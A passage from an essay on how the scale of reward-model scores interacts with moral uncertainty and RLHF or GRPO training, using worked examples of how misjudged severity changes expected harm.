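These reward scores put the two acts in the wrong order, but scores in the right order can fail too. With −4 for the joke and −5 for the fraud, the totals are −7 and −6.5, and the fraud still wins. If p is the credence in the outcome-focused theory, the joke wins only when

p × (outcome gap) > (1 − p) × 2

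where 2 is the gap on the offence-focused theory. With the true outcome gap of 99, the joke wins at any credence above about 2%. With a gap of 1, it needs a credence above two thirds, so someone who was 60% confident that outcomes are what matters would end up assisting a fraudster.

Correct ratios between scores aren't enough if the unit is wrong. Scores of −0.01 and −1 keep the true ratio of 1 to 100, but the totals are −5.005 and −4.5, so the fraud again gets the better total. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. James Hudson and Edward Gracely thought it made hedging between moral theories impossible or pointless. MacAskill and colleagues reply that such comparisons are often meaningful, and that there is a principled way to put theories on one scale when they aren't. When a score is trained on comparisons, its unit comes from how strongly raters agree, so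 it isn't tied to an amount of harm.

### How score gaps become behaviour

Ordinary training also uses the size of the gaps, without any moral theory. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the policy that maximises it. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving reply y, π(y) the trained model's probability, r(y) the reward, and β the weight of the penalty. The objective is

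Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

and the probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, every reply satisfies

r(y) − β [ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

where λ is the same for all replies. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. With only two replies, the trained model's odds are the starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/β).

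For the prompt about boiling an egg, 90% of raters rejected the insult, which gave a fitted gap of 2.20. For the prompt about cleaning a bathroom, 70% rejected the toxic advice, which gave a gap of 0.85. If β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give the good and bad reply, training produces odds of 9 to 1 against the insult and 7 to 3 against the toxic advice. The trained model then insults the user 10% of the time and recommends the toxic mixture 30% of the time. Raters picked the bad replies at the same rates, so the model reproduces their mistakes.

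If the insult does 1 unit of harm and the toxic advice does 100, the expected harm from answering each prompt once is

0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.1

Swapping the gaps, so that the graver harm has the larger penalty, gives

0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.3

Both reward models rank every pair correctly, but one leads to almost three times as much harm. The difference depends on β:

| β | Chance of insult | Chance of toxic advice | Expected harm | Expected harm, gaps swapped |
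|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 39.8 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 30.1 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 15.5% | 15.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | Almost 0 | 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

At a β of 0.1, both bad replies almost disappear, so the size of the gaps hardly matters in absolute terms. But developers can't simply make β tiny. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that the penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto narrow, high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. The formula describes an ideal end point, which real training may not reach.

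Some training algorithms discard much of the information about severity. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse Group Relative Policy Optimisation, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GRPO samples a group of replies to a prompt and rescales their rewards:

rescaled reward = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In a group of two, the better reply always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores are. The insult and the toxic advice would count equally, even if the reward model had graded their severity perfectly.

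Larger groups keep some of the spacing. Rewards of −1, −2 and −10 become 0.83, 0.58 and −1.41, while −1, −2 and −3 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. GRPO therefore still preserves some information about how much worse one reply to a prompt is than the others. But multiplying all of a prompt's rewards by 100 doesn't change the normalized values, so GRPO loses the difference between a prompt whose worst reply is rude and one whose worst reply is deadly. Vojnovic and Yun show that subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this loss.

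### When a ranking is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* defends a much weaker standard than proportionality. It argues that a reward model exists to identify the good response, so its scores need to be correct only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change that preserves their order. This is right when a developer generates several replies to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, and approximately right when β is very small.

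A ranking can settle a moral choice too, if one option is at least as good as the others on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally and isn't sure whether animal welfare matters. She should order the risotto, because it is better on one view and no worse on the other. An assistant that can politely decline both the joke and the fraud may face the same kind of choice, since both theories might rank declining first. The numbers matter when every option is worse than another on some theory, as when declining would leave someone without help they need.

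They also matter when developers combine scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the fact that many transformations preserve a reward model's ranking and asks which is best to use before adding a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward. Its answer is to subtract a reference value from each score and take ln σ of the result. Suppose the reference values are 0 and a user can get either of two answers:

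| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum of raw scores | Sum after transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | −2 | 3 | −2.13 |
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.63 |

The transformation leaves the order on each measure unchanged but reverses the choice. Extra helpfulness now counts for little once an answer is clearly helpful, and it can't easily make up for a bad harmlessness score. In the paper's experiments, the transformation produced substantially better results than adding raw scores. But the transformed score represents the probability that an answer is good on a given measure, so it still doesn't measure damage.

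Multiplying scores, as OpenAI does in safe-completion training, requires more than an interval scale. The scale also needs a meaningful zero, because adding 1 to every safety score could change which answer has the highest product.

Weighing risks also requires scores that reflect how much worse one harm is than another. If one reply is certain to do 1 unit of harm and another has a 5% chance of doing 100, the expected harms are 1 and 5, so the first reply is better. A reward model that scored the two harms −1 and −3 would rank them correctly, but the expected scores would be −1 and −0.15, so the riskier reply would score higher.

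### Reward errors that do no damage

Some mistakes about severity have little effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which replies become more likely during policy gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. They found two sorts of error that are mostly harmless:

- The wrong score is still below the average score of the replies the model gives at the start. Training then generally makes the reply less likely anyway.
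- The starting model almost never gives the reply.

If a model's replies average 0 and a plan for poisoning a water supply scores −4 when it should score −100, the error may matter little, because training moves the model away from the plan in either case, though a lower score would push harder. This is a good argument against requiring exact proportions at the bottom of the scale. It doesn't apply when a reward model gives a polite fraud script an above-average score, because training then moves the model toward the script.

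The same analysis also shows that ranking replies correctly may not be enough. In one simulation, the best reply had a reward of 1, a second had 0.8, and the rest had −1. When the starting model gave the second reply much more often than the best one, training first settled on the second and stalled there. When the researchers lowered the second reply's reward to −1, training went straight to the best reply. If the second reply were the toxic cleaning advice, scoring it only slightly below the safe advice could make training stall on it in the same way.

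But this result is also a reason not to require penalties to be proportional to harm. If the second reply were only mildly rude, exaggerating its penalty would speed up training. The most accurate severity score and the most useful training reward can therefore differ. Shang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small model to follow two instructions at once. With half credit for each instruction, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, while a reward for following both could teach both. By analogy, a reward that gives partial credit for minor violations might leave a model still committing them.

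The theory covers a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, and its practical value is modest so far. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, ranking accuracy usually predicted training results better when it was adjusted to ignore errors that should be harmless under the theory, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Wrongs that don't depend on damage

Everything so far assumes that an act is worse if it does more damage, but many moral theories reject this. An insult may be wrong because it treats someone with contempt, even if it does no lasting harm. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, gives a more extreme example from Thomas Aquinas, who ranked theft below murder and murder below blasphemy. For Aquinas, the gravity of a sin depended on what kind of duty it violated, and duties to God came first. On such a view, a reward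 model that penalises offensive words more than deadly advice isn't obviously mistaken.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can accommodate this view by giving it its own column, as the example did for the offence-focused theory. But if offensive words also affect the score in the outcome column, the sum counts offence twice. The large gap for the insult about the egg also reflected how easy the insult was to notice, not a considered judgment that insults are grave wrongs.

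Other theories do not use degrees of wrongness. Hurka cites the Stoics, some of whom held that all moral wrongs are equal. Kant's test for certain duties is whether a world where everyone acted the same way would be self-contradictory. On a simple reading, a world either is or isn't, so a lying promise to have lunch would be as serious a wrong as murder. MacAskill and colleagues instead read Kant as ranking murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but without any meaningful distances between them. Their ranking would require only ordinal calibration, and the reading Hurka describes would require only a line between right and wrong.

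Hurka counts it against a theory if it can't distinguish greater from lesser wrongs, and prefers the approach of W. D. Ross. In Ross's theory, people have several duties of different strengths, which they weigh against each other. Hurka thinks our intuitions give these strengths rough numerical values, and that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty to keep a promise. Even so, the seriousness of a wrong needn't be proportional to its outcome. Imagine that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 20 others, so that the duty not to kill is as strong as the duty to save 20 lives. A doctor kills one patient and uses the organs to save fewer than 20. Hurka compares several ways to measure how serious this is:

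| Lives saved | Strength of the duty violated | Gap between the duty violated and the duty fulfilled | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |

All three killings have good outcomes if we count only deaths. Hurka is drawn to a mixed measure like the one in the last column. On that measure the third killing is a very serious wrong, even though it is just one life short of being permissible. Hurka uses only the gap for failures to do enough good, such as saving six people from drowning when one could have saved ten.

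Philosophers who focus on outcomes have a simpler starting point. Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, compares three acts whose consequences are worth 100, 99 and 0. The last seems more wrong than the second because it loses 100 units of value, while the second loses 1. But as the title indicates, Gustafsson also considers how hard it would be to do better, so wrongness isn't simply proportional to the value lost. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, also argues that wrongness varies on a continuous scale.

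These disagreements weaken the case for a proportional measure of wrongness more than the case for a proportional measure of harm. Someone who thinks that killing is permissible only to save at least 20 lives still has to know whether 19 or 20 are at stake. People can use a proportional harm score as an input to that theory, to Gustafsson's and to many others, and then add each theory's other considerations. If the score already includes a penalty for swearing and a bonus for apologies, the harm is hard to separate from the rest.

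### A score that nobody meant as a moral theory

A reward model that predicts raters' preferences perfectly has done its job, even if the raters penalize rudeness more than instructions for making poison gas, so it may be unfair to judge it as a moral theory. Criticizing it for misjudging severity is fairer when people rely on the size of its score, as in Safe RLHF, where low harm scores can offset high ones.

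Some researchers want to use learned rewards as moral evaluations. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a procedure that collects people's moral preferences in simulated scenarios, infers a reward function for each person, and combines these into one for an AI system. They study how to combine moral theories when this system has to act, and deliberately set aside how the theories get their exact values, which is where a badly scaled reward would enter the procedure.

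They do propose a way to handle unreliable evaluations. In their example, a small firefighting robot can save either one unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many people may need. The robot can't reliably predict whether insulin will stay scarce, so Szabo and Modgil lower its credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates saving the insulin. To apply this to the reward scores for the joke and the fraud, we could multiply the credence in the outcome-focused theory by 0.1 for the fraud alone, then rescale the credences to add up to 1. The fraud's total falls from −6 to about −7.6, which is still better than the joke's −8. However far we lower that credence, the fraud's total never drops below −8, its value on the offence-focused theory. Discounting an inaccurate score reduces its influence but doesn't correct it to the −100 it should have been.

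Large magnitudes can also let a very improbable theory determine the result, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose someone has 1% credence in a theory that gives the crude joke a value of −100,000. That theory contributes −1,000 to the joke's total, which is far worse than the −54 for the fraud, so the joke ranks as worse than the fraud because of a theory the person thinks is almost certainly false. A scale that compresses extreme values would prevent this, but it would also understate harms that really are extreme.

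MacAskill and colleagues recommend choosing a decision rule that fits the available information, and using the Borda rule when theories only rank the options. This voting method gives each option points for its rank under each theory and weights the points by credence in that theory. A developer who trusts the order of a reward model's scores but not the gaps between them could follow the same advice. For the joke and the fraud, though, the two theories have equal credence and rank the options in opposite orders, so the Borda rule gives a tie. Breaking the tie in favour of the joke requires evidence from outside the rankings about how much worse the fraud is.
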